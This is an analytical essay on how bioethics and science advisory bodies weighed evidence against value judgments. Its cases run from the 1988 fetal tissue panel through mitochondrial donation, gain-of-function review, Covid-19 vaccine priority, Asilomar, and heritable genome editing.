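*Abortion Politics, Science, and Research Ethics* (Fletcher, 1992) reports that on December 5, 1988, the panel voted 18 to 3 that federal support was "acceptable public policy" if the government adopted its guidelines. In the closest vote, 17 members agreed that the woman's consent was enough, within limits such as the father's right to object, while three disagreed and one abstained. Two panel members who opposed abortion, James Bopp and the theologian James Burtchaell, argued in a joint dissent that a woman who chooses abortion gives up any authority over the fetus.

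A majority of the panel did not think the forecast increase in abortions had to be zero. In a concurring statement that ten other members joined at least in part, the law professor John Robertson argued that some increase would not be a decisive objection. He noted that society builds bridges and highways knowing that some people will die, if the goal is worthwhile, the deaths are not too numerous and the builders take reasonable precautions. Robertson did not say how many additional abortions would be too many. His comparison also assumes that a fetal death should count no more than a death on a building site, and that an abortion resembles an accident, which the panel members who opposed abortion would not accept.

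J. David Bleich, a rabbi and law professor, weighed the same considerations and reached the opposite conclusion. He thought additional abortions were certain because the safeguards would sometimes fail, while the benefits were distant and might never come. He therefore concluded that the duty to avoid the abortions outweighed the duty to help patients. He seems to have left room to change his mind if privately funded research produced a reliable treatment. He and Robertson disagreed about both the facts and the values, so a good study could have narrowed only their factual disagreement.

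In November 1989 the new health secretary, Louis Sullivan, rejected the panel's advice and extended the suspension indefinitely. He was convinced that funding the research would increase the number of abortions by giving undecided women another reason to have one. He also doubted that staff could keep the decision to donate separate from the decision to have an abortion if they had to discuss donation beforehand. His assistant secretary, James Mason, later wrote that the department would oppose funding "if just one additional fetus were lost".

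No realistic study could have met Mason's standard. American women were having about 1.5 million abortions a year, so an increase of 0.1% would have meant 1,500 more, which researchers could not have distinguished from ordinary year-to-year changes. For someone who accepts no increase at all, better evidence could strengthen the case against funding but could almost never overturn it. Mason's position was also hard to reconcile with the department's tolerance of private research, which could encourage abortions in the same way. Sullivan even pointed out that private funders could continue the work.

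Sullivan had a practical reason to continue the suspension "indefinitely" rather than impose a permanent ban. Fletcher reports that a ban would have required formal rule-making, with public comment and a greater risk of defeat in court, while the suspension was already in place. A congressman asked the department for evidence that transplants would increase abortions and complained that it had produced none.

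President Clinton lifted the suspension in January 1993, and Congress wrote many of the panel's safeguards into law that year. The number of abortions fell from about 1.5 million in 1993 to 1.3 million in 2000. Because many other things affect the number, this decline is evidence against a large increase but not against a small one. The decline also did not test the critics' main fear, which was about a successful treatment that many patients would want.

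No such treatment arrived. In 2001 Curt Freed of the University of Colorado and his colleagues published a trial with 40 Parkinson's patients, half of whom had only sham surgery. After a year, patients who had received fetal cells did not rate their improvement significantly higher than the others did. Clinical tests showed some benefit in patients aged 60 or under, but about 15% of all transplant recipients later developed uncontrolled movements. A second trial, published in 2003, also found no significant benefit overall, and more than half of its transplant recipients developed uncontrolled movements.

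The panel had accepted that animal studies justified human trials for Parkinson's disease and diabetes. That may well have been correct, since researchers learned from the trials that the treatment worked less well than hoped. But most of the public argument had weighed abortions against a large medical benefit. Patricia King, who also sat on this panel, wrote in a commentary on Childress's study that members might have examined the scientific basis for transplants more closely if they had thought more about policy as well as ethics. Windom had devoted most of his questions to abortion, and the panel spent most of its time on it too.

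### The President's Council

President George W. Bush created the President's Council on Bioethics in 2001 and made the bioethicist Leon Kass its chairman. This time the dispute was among the council's own members. Blackburn and Rowley (2004) complained in *Reason as Our Guide* that two recent council reports presented the science incompletely and perpetuated myths. Rowley was a biologist on the council, as was Elizabeth Blackburn until she lost her seat a week before the essay appeared.

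According to BioEdge's *Sacked scientist campaigns for unbiases US science policy*, they thought the council had underestimated what embryonic stem cells might do for patients and misrepresented the motives of scientists who study ageing. Blackburn told the *Boston Globe* that members had made many comments on a report but obtained only small changes.

Nobody could have settled in 2004 how many treatments embryonic stem cells would eventually provide, but it was much easier to check whether the council had described the existing research fairly. The council had commissioned reviews from outside scientists for its stem cell report and printed them as appendices. The disagreement was about the council's own account of the science, which most readers would rely on. A few independent specialists could have compared that account with the reviews within weeks.

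The argument quickly turned to why the White House had declined to give Blackburn another term. *A Bush Bioethics Brawl* (Zorich, 2004) reports that she believed it was because she had supported cloning for medical research and opposed limits on stem cell funding. Kass denied this in *We Don't Play Politics with Science* (Washington Post, 2004). He praised Blackburn's expertise and said that her opinions had nothing to do with her replacement, which he thought was clear from the council's meetings and the views of the remaining members. He also called the charge that the president had stacked the council with conservatives "malicious and false", and later described the council as "diverse by design".

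Rowley shared Blackburn's criticisms and kept her seat, which supports Kass's account. But Zimmer (2004), in *Bioethics of–and in–the Brain*, noted that the three new members, two political scientists and a surgeon, had already taken positions on abortion and stem cells that matched the administration's. The public record does not show why the White House made the change. Kass's article came out two days before the biologists' essay, so it could not answer their scientific objections in detail. Even if he was right about the dismissal, the council might still have described the research unfairly.

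Other writers questioned how much the scientific dispute mattered. In *Ethics as Our Guide*, Cook (2004) was willing to grant the biologists' complaints about details but denied that a fuller account of the benefits would justify destroying embryos. This is correct for anyone who thinks no medical benefit could justify it, but not for someone who weighs embryos against patients, because that person's conclusion may depend on how likely a treatment is. A council with both kinds of member needed an accurate estimate of that likelihood, even though some members would never use it.

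Sinsheimer (2004), in *Beyond Therapy …*, regretted Blackburn's dismissal but thought that she and Rowley had avoided the main question in the council's report on enhancement. The council had asked what would follow if certain research succeeded. Replying that scientists could not yet do these things, and might never be able to, did not answer that question. This is a fair point about conditional arguments, but it does not excuse errors about current research or scientists' motives.

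McLaren (2004), in *Scientists and Bioethics Councils*, suggested that any bioethics council of ten to twenty people include at least two or three scientists who know the field. The President's Council met that standard and still had this dispute. Scientists on a council can point out an error but cannot correct it if the chairman, the staff or a majority of the council disagree.

### Time, burden of proof and checking

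The psychosurgery commission could get new evidence because surgeons had been operating for years, and it had enough time and money to send people to examine the results. The fetal tissue panel needed to know how women would respond to a treatment that did not yet exist, and the suspension of funding held back the research that might have created it. With more time, the panel could have commissioned interviews with women who were considering abortion, but this would have helped only a little because people are often poor at predicting what they would do. A small funded trial might later have revealed a large effect on abortion decisions in the clinics that took part. NIH could have offered such a trial as a temporary arrangement, although it would not have satisfied Mason.

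When the evidence was inconclusive, the existing policy usually stayed in place. Psychosurgery was legal in most places when the National Commission met, and the commissioners asked whether their studies rebutted the presumption that every form of it was unsafe and useless. That test was easy to pass, because one useful operation was enough. If Congress had passed the 1973 ban on psychosurgery, the same 61 patients might have seemed too little evidence to lift it. Federal funding for fetal transplants had already stopped when the panel met, so its members had to persuade a health secretary to restart it. In both cases officials or legislators had chosen the default before the advisers started work, and neither group of advisers had agreed in advance how much evidence should be enough to change it.

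The National Commission divided the burden of proof more carefully than this suggests. It allowed an adult living at home to have surgery before anyone had shown that it worked, but not a patient in an institution. The commissioners thought a mistaken approval would be worse for people who might find it hard to refuse, so they asked for more evidence in those cases. That is a value judgment, and they stated it openly enough for King to argue with it.

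Independent research improved the evidence but did not guarantee that others would report it correctly. The MIT and Boston University teams had not performed the operations they assessed, unlike most people who had previously published on psychosurgery. Mirsky was not a complete outsider, since he had been one of the consultants who recommended the study he then led. The larger problem came after the teams had finished, when the commissioners left the seizures out of their explanation and the department then dropped the word "tentative". Blackburn and Rowley also thought that a council had not described the science well in its own writing. A commission could reduce this risk with little effort by asking the researchers to check its summary before members vote, and by printing any objection they still have.

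## When was the science given to a separate expert panel, and did that work?

The commissions on psychosurgery, fetal tissue and stem cells had to describe the science as well as judge the ethics. Governments have also given these jobs to separate groups, and the President's Commission did something similar when medical consultants drew up its tests for brain death. This arrangement can fail if the scientists answer a different question from the one the ethicists need answered, if the ethicists finish before the evidence arrives, if nobody is assigned to combine their work, or if the forecasts turn out wrong. Britain, the United States and Germany each ran into some of these problems between 2011 and 2020.

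### Mitochondrial donation in Britain

Mitochondria produce most of a cell's energy and carry a small amount of their own DNA, which children inherit only from their mothers. Mutations in this DNA can cause severe and sometimes fatal disease. In mitochondrial donation, a doctor removes the nuclear DNA from a donor's egg and replaces it with the nuclear DNA from the mother's egg. This can happen before fertilisation or just after it, in a version called pronuclear transfer. The child gets nuclear DNA from both parents and nearly all of its mitochondria from the donor. The transfer usually carries over a trace of the mother's mitochondrial DNA, and the main safety question became whether that trace could grow later.

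The treatment was illegal in Britain, but a 2008 amendment let Parliament permit it by passing regulations. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which licenses fertility clinics, set up a panel of scientists and doctors to review the evidence. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent ethics advisory body, reviewed the ethics.

| Date | Who | Step |
|---|---|---|
| April 2011 | HFEA panel | First review of safety and effectiveness |
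| June 2012 | Nuffield Council | Ethical review |
| 2012 | HFEA | Public workshops, a survey and an open consultation |
| March 2013 | HFEA panel | Second review |
| June 2013 | Government | Decision to draft regulations |
| February to May 2014 | Government | Consultation on the details of the regulations, not the principle |
| June 2014 | HFEA panel | Third review |
| February 2015 | Parliament | Approval of the regulations |
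| 2016 | HFEA panel | Fourth review, on whether clinics could start |

The panel's instructions limited it to the science. The HFEA's *Scientific review of the safety and efficacy of methods* (2013) covered only safety and effectiveness, not ethical or legal issues. In the HFEA's *Third scientific review of the safety and efficacy of methods* (2014), the panel added that the decision to change the law was "quite properly for Parliament" and rested on more than science. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Novel techniques for the prevention of mitochondrial DNA disorders* addressed the ethics. According to the charity Progress Educational Trust, the council found the treatment ethically permissible provided that further research established its safety. The scientific and ethical reviews therefore fitted together well, except that the council's condition set no standard for how safe the treatment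 had to be.

In its first three reviews, the panel reported that the evidence did not suggest the techniques were unsafe. That could mean researchers had looked hard for harm and found none, or that they had hardly looked. In 2014 the panel knew of no patient who had received the treatment, and it listed experiments that researchers still had to complete before any clinic offered it. *UK Agency’s Update on “Three-Person IVF” Leaves Safety Questions Unresolved*, published by the Center for Genetics and Society, an American advocacy group, called these "tepid conclusions". The panel was open about the missing experiments, but a politician who quoted only the main finding would have made the treatment sound better tested than it was.

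Parliament voted before those experiments were complete. The vote did not approve an untested treatment, because the HFEA still had to be satisfied about safety before it licensed a clinic. By the time of the HFEA's *Scientific review* (2016), researchers had done most of the work the panel wanted, but they had found a new problem. Three laboratories had grown stem cell lines from embryos made with the techniques, and in 5 of 31 lines the mother's mitochondrial DNA had increased from a trace, sometimes to nearly 100%. Nobody knew whether this would happen in a fetus, but if it did, the child could develop the disease that the treatment was supposed to prevent.

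The panel considered telling clinics to wait until researchers understood the cause. It rejected this as "too cautious, especially when the need is real", and called the techniques "sufficiently safe to proceed cautiously" for patients who were unlikely to benefit from embryo testing, the existing way to reduce the risk. Rudner would have recognised this as a value judgment about how much evidence is enough. The judgment also depended on what counts as a need. A couple could already avoid the disease with a donated egg, as the panel had noted in 2013, but the child would not be genetically related to the mother. Someone who cares little about genetic relatedness could reasonably think even a small extra risk to the child is too much.

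This value premise predated the panel. The Nuffield Council had counted a genetic tie to the child among the benefits, and Parliament had legalised the treatment knowing that egg donation existed. But the panel decided how much risk that benefit could justify, which neither the Council nor Parliament had settled. It gave its reasons, restricted the treatment to a small group and left the final decision to the HFEA's board. This seems a defensible way for scientists to make a value judgment that nobody else has made, although the board or the Nuffield Council could have made it beforehand.

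The panel made another ethical choice that drew less attention. In 2011 it recommended testing pronuclear transfer in monkeys, but in 2013 it dropped the requirement, mainly because macaque embryos seemed a poor guide to human ones. It also thought it wrong to experiment on primates if the results were unlikely to be informative, even though its instructions excluded ethics. By 2014 its terms allowed for ethical issues "directly relevant to proposed research". A judgment about animal welfare had therefore helped determine what evidence there would be about risks to children.

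The Nuffield Council wrote its ethical review four years before the stem cell findings, and its account of the benefits was too optimistic. According to Progress Educational Trust, the council weighed the benefits of children and later generations being born free of mitochondrial disorders. But the scientific panel warned in 2013 that girls born after the treatment might pass the disease on, and in 2016 it spoke only of reducing the risk. There was no second ethical review, so the council had not examined the treatment that patients were going to receive. It would probably have reached the same conclusion, since a large reduction in the risk of a fatal disease is still a large benefit.

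### What happened to the children

The HFEA licensed a clinic in Newcastle in 2017, and eight children had been born by July 2025. *Mitochondrial Donation and PGT to Reduce Risk of Mitochondrial DNA Disease* (Hyslop, Blakely and colleagues, 2025) reports that a standard test detected no mutated mitochondrial DNA in the blood of five of them. In the other three, 5%, 12% and 16% of the mitochondrial DNA was mutated. These levels are higher than those in 62 of the clinic's embryos that were unsuitable for treatment, where the average was about 1.2% and the maximum 3.9%. The share of mitochondrial DNA that came from the mother had probably grown in at least two of the children, as the panel had feared, though far less than in the worst cell lines. The risk of symptoms rises when more than about 60% of the mitochondrial DNA is mutated.

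*Mitochondrial Donation within a Reproductive Care Pathway for mtDNA Disease* (McFarland, Hyslop and colleagues, 2025) reports that all eight children were healthy at birth and have developed normally so far. One had high blood fats and an irregular heartbeat, both of which responded to treatment. Another had a form of infant epilepsy that stopped by itself. With so few children, the doctors could not tell whether the procedure had contributed to either illness. They also could not test organs such as the heart or brain, where levels of faulty mitochondrial DNA may differ from those in blood.

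Eight births are too few to rule out the danger that worried the panel, that the mother's mitochondrial DNA could take over. Two of the children are identical twins, so the eight came from only seven embryos. If the mother's DNA took over in 15% of embryos, there would still be about a 32% chance (0.85 to the power of 7) that it did so in none of the seven. Hyslop and colleagues also cite an infertility trial in which one of six babies had 40% to 60% of its mother's mitochondrial DNA. That trial was not meant to prevent mitochondrial disease, but a similar level of mutated DNA could have made a child ill.

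The panel was less successful at predicting patients' choices. It had argued that prenatal testing would make the risk "manageable to some extent", while recognising that some women would decline. None of the patients in the Newcastle series chose it, perhaps for good reasons such as the risk of miscarriage. British rules also prevented the clinic from measuring the mutated DNA in the embryos it implanted, so doctors learned the levels only after birth. The panel of scientists and doctors might have foreseen the refusals if it had asked prospective patients whether they would accept the test, which would have been much easier than finding out why stem cells revert.

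There is still little follow-up on the children. The Center for Genetics and Society's *UK Researchers Announce Eight Babies Born Through Three-Person IVF, but Questions Remain* gives their ages in July 2025 as five months to just over two years, and the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that the team will examine them again at five. The panel had advised against using the techniques for infertility in otherwise healthy people, which British law also forbids. However, a *Nature* investigation, summarised in Liu (2026), *线粒体替代疗法安全性引发争议*, found clinics in Asia, Europe and the Americas offering the techniques for that purpose, with very little evidence that they help.

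### Gain-of-function research in the United States

In gain-of-function research, scientists change an organism so that it gains a new ability or improves an existing one. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) notes that the term is broad, but the policy dispute is about experiments that might make dangerous viruses worse. Supporters think such experiments help countries prepare for pandemics, while critics fear an accident or deliberate misuse. In October 2014 the US government paused funding for some of this work on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses and asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) for advice.

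NSABB first had to advise on how to study the risks and benefits, which it did in its *Framework for Risk and Benefit Assessments of GOF Research*, approved unanimously in May 2015. It then had to recommend how the government should evaluate proposed experiments. NIH hired a company, Gryphon Scientific, to carry out the risk study and commissioned the bioethicist Michael Selgelid to write a separate ethical analysis.

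*Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2016) describes how Gryphon divided its eight-month study. Gryphon quantified the risk of accidents, partly quantified security threats, and assessed the benefits separately. Its task was to compare the risk with that of research on unmodified viruses. This was sensible because analysts can often compare two risks more reliably than they can estimate either one. But a comparison alone cannot show whether a risk is acceptable. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an experiment is ten times as risky as ordinary work. If ordinary work has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of causing an outbreak each year, the experiment has a 1 in 100,000 chance. If ordinary work has a 1 in 1,000 chance, the experiment has a 1 in 100 chance. Many people who would permit the experiment in the first case would forbid it in the second.

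Selgelid had to work without Gryphon's final results, which Gryphon presented to the board in January 2016. His slides from September 2015, *Gain of Function Research* (Selgelid, 2015), list his tasks as reviewing the ethical literature, examining existing ways of making such decisions and developing a framework that NSABB could use to interpret the risk study. His final white paper, *Gain-of-Function Research* (Selgelid, 2016), sets out several criteria by which an experiment can be better or worse, such as how much the world needs the knowledge and whether the benefits are in proportion to the risks. He places experiments on a spectrum and deliberately avoids a sharp line between acceptable and unacceptable ones.

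This makes sense for a framework that has to cover very different experiments, but it left neither Gryphon nor Selgelid with the task of saying how much added risk a given benefit would justify. Gryphon could say how much riskier an experiment was than ordinary work, and Selgelid could explain why risk had to be in proportion to benefit.

NSABB was the only group that could fill the gap. According to the NSABB's *Working Paper on Gain-of-Function Studies* (2015), its working group considered existing policy, the risk study, the ethical issues and the views of interested groups. The timetable left little room for the ethics to influence the risk study. Gryphon's results and the working group's draft report were on the agenda of the same January meeting, according to the minutes (NSABB, 2016). If members had decided then that they needed absolute risks, Gryphon would have had to reopen a study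 it had nearly finished. The board met on May 24 to finalise its recommendations.

The board advised that only a small group of experiments needed additional review before the government funded them. Reviewers would have to judge, among other things, whether the potential benefits justified the risks. The government adopted a similar review process in December 2017 and lifted the pause. Case-by-case review was reasonable because no single number could have suited every experiment. It also meant that nobody had yet made the central value judgment when Gryphon, Selgelid and NSABB finished their work. Reviewers would have to make it for each proposal.

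Nothing that has happened since can show whether Gryphon's estimates were right. Ten years without a serious accident would be about 99% likely if the yearly chance of one were 1 in 1,000, and about 98% likely if it were 1 in 500. Anyone who uses such estimates has to rely on the quality of the method and data behind them.

The policy was also easy to displace. A broader 2024 replacement was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. One day earlier, President Trump signed an executive order directing the White House science office to revise or replace it within 120 days, and NIH moved to terminate or suspend funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research. That July, the Congressional Research Service (2025) found it unclear whether the older policies still applied to research that the 2024 policy would have covered. Calling research "dangerous" involves both technical and value judgments, so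 officials still have to make some version of the judgment that the earlier review left open.

### Vaccine priority in Germany

By September 2020 German officials expected a Covid-19 vaccine within months but knew there would be too few doses at first. On September 21 the health minister, Jens Spahn, commissioned a paper on who should get it first. *How should access to a COVID-19 vaccine be regulated?* (Buyx, 2020) lists three participants: the Standing Committee on Vaccination (STIKO), whose 18 experts issue the country's official vaccination recommendations, and delegates from the German Ethics Council and the national academy of sciences, the Leopoldina. The group published its paper on November 9.

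Writing together made it easier to match the scientific questions to the ethical ones, since an ethicist who needed to know the death rate among care home residents could ask a colleague. The group agreed that priority should not rest on medical and epidemiological findings alone, as the Leopoldina put it when the paper came out. According to The Local's *How Germany's historical scars are affecting its Covid-19 vaccine strategy* (2020), the paper recommended vaccinating older people and those with existing illnesses first, especially in care homes, then health and care workers, and then people in essential public services.

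The decision to vaccinate the oldest first depends on medical facts and on whether the aim is to save as many lives as possible or as many years of life. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 1,000 doses prevent either the deaths of ten 85-year-olds, who would each have lived another six years, or the death of one 50-year-old, who would have lived another 32. Vaccinating the older group saves more lives and also more years, 60 against 32. If the same doses prevented the deaths of two 50-year-olds, vaccinating the younger group would save 64 years, and the two aims would conflict. Because the risk of dying from Covid-19 rose so steeply with age, people with different values could often agree on the order. A joint paper makes it harder to tell whether members shared the same values or had different values that led to the same order.

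The ethicists had to write their paper before trial results were available. Pfizer and BioNTech announced their first efficacy results on the day it appeared. Nobody yet knew how well any vaccine would stop transmission. If one stopped it well, vaccinating younger people with many contacts might have protected the old better than vaccinating the old themselves. The group therefore limited what it decided. The German Ethics Council version of the paper describes it as a guide for STIKO, which would write the detailed recommendation later. STIKO did so in December, using trial data.

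This arrangement let the technical advice change without a new debate about ethics. In early 2021 STIKO recommended AstraZeneca's vaccine only for people under 65, because the trials had included too few older people. It then extended the recommendation to all adults. After reports of rare blood clots in younger recipients, it advised giving the vaccine mainly to people aged 60 and over. Each change affected who could get the vaccine sooner, but the reasons for protecting vulnerable people first still applied.

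The group's forecasts were short-term and mostly correct. The German Ethics Council's *Recommendations for fair and regulated access to a COVID-19 vaccine* (2020) predicted the first vaccines as early as the start of 2021 and too few doses for everyone who wanted one. Germany began vaccinating on December 27, 2020, and kept its priority order until June 2021. These predictions were much easier than those in the other two cases because several vaccines were already in large trials and governments had published their orders.

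The paper also said that sufficiently precise legislation must back the order of priority. The health ministry set the order by regulation in December, and lawyers disputed whether it could do so without a more specific act of parliament. The agreement between the scientists and ethicists on who should go first could not settle who had the authority to decide.

### Who put the parts together

The German paper benefited because STIKO members helped write the ethical criteria and then turned them into a detailed list. They knew what the criteria were meant to achieve and could revise the list as data arrived. In Britain, the HFEA did something similar over a longer period. It organised the scientific reviews and the public consultation, and after 2015 it had to approve each patient's treatment. NSABB combined the two American studies but would not be deciding on individual experiments, so it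 could more easily leave the hardest judgment to later reviewers.

These differences may not explain the results. Germany was ranking people for a treatment that nearly everyone agreed was desirable, while the American board was considering experiments that could, at worst, cause a pandemic. A joint group like Germany's might have struggled just as much with those experiments. Separate reports also let outsiders check the risk estimates without wondering whether the ethicists had influenced them, and a joint group would have lost that advantage.

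NSABB could nevertheless have easily spotted the American gap early. Before Gryphon started, the board could have given Selgelid two or three invented risk results and asked what he would recommend for each. If he had said that it depended on the absolute risk, the board would have known in 2015 that a purely comparative study would not be enough. The Nuffield Council could have done the same with a treatment that left some children with 16% of the mutated DNA.

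## How did advisory bodies set the limits of their mandate?

The British panel on mitochondrial donation had instructions that excluded ethics. Other bodies have set such limits themselves, as the fetal tissue panel did when it declined to judge whether abortion was wrong. Such a limit may honestly reflect what the members know, but it also affects who decides the excluded questions.

### Boundary-work

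Philosophers have never agreed on what separates science from everything else, but people still draw the line in practice, as when schools teach chemistry and not alchemy. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, Gieryn (1983) studied how scientists draw it. He used "boundary-work" to mean the way they describe science in public to set it apart from religion, engineering or politics. When a group says that a question is outside its competence, it also claims the competence to answer other questions.

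One of Gieryn's examples is an American dispute of 1982. The Reagan administration feared that open publication was helping the Soviet military, and the Defense Department had just blocked about 150 of the 626 papers at an engineering conference. A panel of the National Academy of Sciences said that universities produce basic knowledge, not recipes for weapons, so the government should leave their research alone. But when the panel argued for better funding, it claimed that American military strength depended on this same research. Gieryn did not accuse its members of bad faith, since science is both pure and useful. His point was that they drew the boundary between science and its military uses differently depending on whether they were protecting scientists' independence or their budgets.

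Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and law, examined the role of scientists who advise regulators in *The Fifth Branch* (1990). She found that insisting on a strict separation of science from policy often produced more conflict than letting advisers and officials work out the boundary together.

If Gieryn is right, an advisory body's own account of its limits is weak evidence of where its competence ends. It is more useful to ask whether anyone else was ready to answer the question the body left out, and whether the body could answer its own question without also answering the one it left out.

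### Asilomar and laboratory safety

In 1973 biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and grow the result in bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. A year later a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone some of these experiments, such as putting genes from tumour viruses into bacteria. It also called for an international meeting, which took place at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975.

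In *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues describe a meeting of "involved scientists" who would review progress and discuss the potential biohazards. Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened it by setting aside the alteration of human genes and biological weapons. The organisers had practical reasons. They had less than four days, the pause was holding up research, the participants knew far more about bacteria than about ethics or arms control, and gene therapy seemed a long way off.

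Almost all the participants agreed that each experiment needed containment to match its estimated risk. Containment could be physical, such as sealed cabinets, or biological, such as bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The US government issued guidelines along these lines in 1976, and research resumed.

Critics objected that the scientists had judged their own work. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that they had made public policy in private, on matters well beyond their technical competence. The historian Susan Wright later argued, in *Molecular Politics* (1994), that treating the problem as one of containment let the people who wanted to do the experiments keep control of it. The organisers were also more willing to consider future benefits than future misuse. In their *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975), they admitted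 that the technique had no practical application yet but saw "every reason to believe" that it would have some.

Berg defended the narrow scope in a 2008 essay in *Nature*. He thought a similar meeting on stem cells or genetically modified crops would end in acrimony, because people's religious, ethical and commercial commitments would prevent agreement. This is plausible, since the participants at Asilomar struggled to agree even on safety, and the organisers spent the last night rewriting their statement.

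Even this narrow scope involved value judgments. How much containment is enough depends on how much risk a laboratory may impose on its neighbours, and the neighbours had not been at Asilomar. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of the planned research at Harvard and MIT and asked a board of residents to review it. After months of hearings, the board recommended letting the work go ahead with a few extra safeguards. This suggests that Asilomar could have included the public and still reached agreement on laboratory safety, though the residents were not asked about gene therapy or weapons either.

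Weapons were the more urgent of those two subjects, and delaying the other did little harm. In 1980 leaders of three American religious organisations wrote to President Carter that nobody was overseeing the ethics of genetic engineering. The President's Commission took up the question and published *Splicing Life* in 1982, years before doctors were ready to try gene therapy. The treaty banning biological weapons, however, had no system of inspections when it came into force a month after Asilomar, and the Soviet Union was already building a secret programme that would use the new genetics. A meeting of biologists could hardly have stopped that programme, but it could have asked who would watch for it.

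### Vaccinating 12 to 15 year olds

By the summer of 2021, Britain had offered Covid-19 vaccines to all adults, and ministers had to decide whether to offer them to children. Four groups considered the question for healthy 12- to 15-year-olds, and each left part of it to the next.

| Who | Question | Answer | Left to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines regulator, June 4 | Do the benefits of the Pfizer vaccine exceed its risks at this age? | Yes | Whether to offer it |
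| Joint Committee on Vaccination and Immunisation (JCVI), September 3 | Is the health benefit large enough to offer it to every child? | No | Effects on schooling and society |
| Chief medical officers of the four UK nations, September 13 | Do the wider effects on these children's health tip the balance? | Yes, for one dose | Non-medical considerations |
| Ministers, September 13 | Should the health service offer it? | Yes | Each family's choice |

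The JCVI, a committee of unpaid experts, has terms of reference that cover the burden of disease, the safety and efficacy of vaccines, and the impact and cost-effectiveness of vaccination (Lim, 2025, *Second Witness Statement of Wei Shen Lim*). The terms neither mention schooling nor exclude it.

The JCVI (2021) estimated that a million first doses would prevent about 87 hospital admissions and cause 3 to 17 cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. A million second doses would prevent only about 6 more admissions and cause 12 to 34 cases. Each dose would also prevent roughly 13 to 15 cases per million of a rare inflammatory illness. Most myocarditis cases cleared up quickly, but nobody yet knew their long-term effects. The committee concluded that the benefits were "marginally greater" than the known harms but too small to justify offering the vaccine to everyone.

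Calling the benefit "too small" is a value judgment, and the committee did not state how large a benefit would have been enough. Part of its stated reasoning was that the British public cares more about the safety of childhood vaccines than about their benefits. Its advice therefore contained a value premise, even though the committee had confined itself to health.

Lim, who chaired the committee's work on Covid-19, explained to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) why it had left schooling out. Members had asked the Department for Education what it means for a pupil to miss five days of school, but officials could not say, because it depends on the pupil's year and how close exams are. Lim also thought that most absences came from isolation rules, not illness. The chief medical officers had more responsibility for those rules, so the committee suggested that ministers ask them.

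The UK Chief Medical Officers' *Universal vaccination of children and young people aged 12 to 15 years* (2021) took the JCVI's figures on individual risks and benefits as given. The officers also considered the harm that lost schooling does to children's mental health and later lives, which they thought greatest in deprived areas. They judged that vaccination would probably reduce outbreaks in schools, and that this was enough to justify offering a first dose. They counted only benefits to the children, not to older relatives or teachers. They attached the published evidence they had used, but gave no figure for the school days that vaccination would save.

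Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, denied in a statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that one group of experts had overruled another, as many people believed, and pointed out that the JCVI had suggested the referral. He is right that the two groups answered different questions, but they also disagreed about a fact. The JCVI thought any effect of vaccination on transmission might be relatively small. Whitty cited estimates that vaccinated people who got infected were 35% to 50% less likely to pass the virus on, although exact data for children did not exist. The case for saving school days depended on this technical judgment, and the second group was more optimistic about it than the first.

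The chief medical officers brought schooling within their mandate by calling education one of the most important drivers of public health, which in Gieryn's terms expanded their territory. The JCVI soon changed its own limits too. In February 2022 it advised a non-urgent vaccine offer for 5 to 11 year olds, and the RCPCH, the professional body for British paediatricians, lists educational impact among the considerations in that advice. This suggests that the limit the JCVI set in September 2021 was partly a choice.

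Outsiders could not easily tell who had set the limits of the JCVI's mandate. In July 2021 Peter English, a retired public health consultant, inferred in comments to the Science Media Centre that somebody had instructed the committee to consider only hospital admissions and deaths. Independent SAGE complained in its *Call for more transparency around JCVI recommendations for childhood vaccination against COVID-19* that the committee had released no minutes of its Covid-19 meetings since February. There was confusion inside government too. Officials briefing a health minister listed ethics among the matters the JCVI had left "for others to consider", but Lim later testified that the committee had considered ethics.

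Even so, the arrangement mostly worked. The chief medical officers answered within eleven days, and Lim joined their group, which helped them avoid misreading his committee's figures. The sequence of advice also helped the health secretary, Sajid Javid, resist pressure from the prime minister to vaccinate children faster. Javid told the inquiry he had replied that there was a process to follow. If the JCVI had changed its answer after adding a benefit it could not measure, people could reasonably have suspected that it had given in to that pressure.

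Hallett (2026), in *Module 4 Report*, the inquiry's report on vaccines, found the approach to vaccinating children justified, though she called the referral a departure from the JCVI's usual process. Jones (2026), a retired paediatrician who campaigned against the programme, disputes these findings in *Module 4 report from a children's perspective*, arguing that such a fine balance was a reason to wait for more safety data. The chief medical officers' argument was strongest for children in the most deprived areas, but Hallett found that these children were half as likely to get a first dose as those in the least deprived areas.

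### A path to heritable genome editing

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose DNA he had edited when they were embryos. Such changes are heritable, so the twins could pass them on to their children. In response, the American national academies of medicine and sciences and Britain's Royal Society set up an international commission to describe how the technique could move safely from the laboratory to the clinic if a country decided to allow it. The World Health Organization formed a committee on its governance.

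The commission's report, *Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020), advised against any attempt at pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers could edit embryos precisely and reliably, which they could not yet do. It recommended limiting the first uses to serious diseases caused by a single gene, in couples with little or no chance of having a healthy, genetically related child. It also said that a country should hold a wide public debate before approving any use.

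These conditions partly settle the question the commission had set aside. Calling a disease "serious" involves both a technical and a value judgment, and the restriction to couples who could not otherwise have a healthy genetic child gives weight to genetic parenthood, as the British had done with mitochondrial donation.

Describing a path may also encourage people to take it. This is harder to establish, but the earlier history gives some reason to think so. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit called clinical use irresponsible without proof of safety and "broad societal consensus". In 2017 a committee of the American academies did not require consensus and concluded that trials might be permissible under strict conditions. In 2018 the organisers of a second summit called for a path to such trials, and in 2020 the commission described one. Each group could regard its work as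 the next technical step, but none found that society had agreed. People who spoke with He have said that he took the 2017 report as permission, although his experiment broke several of its conditions.

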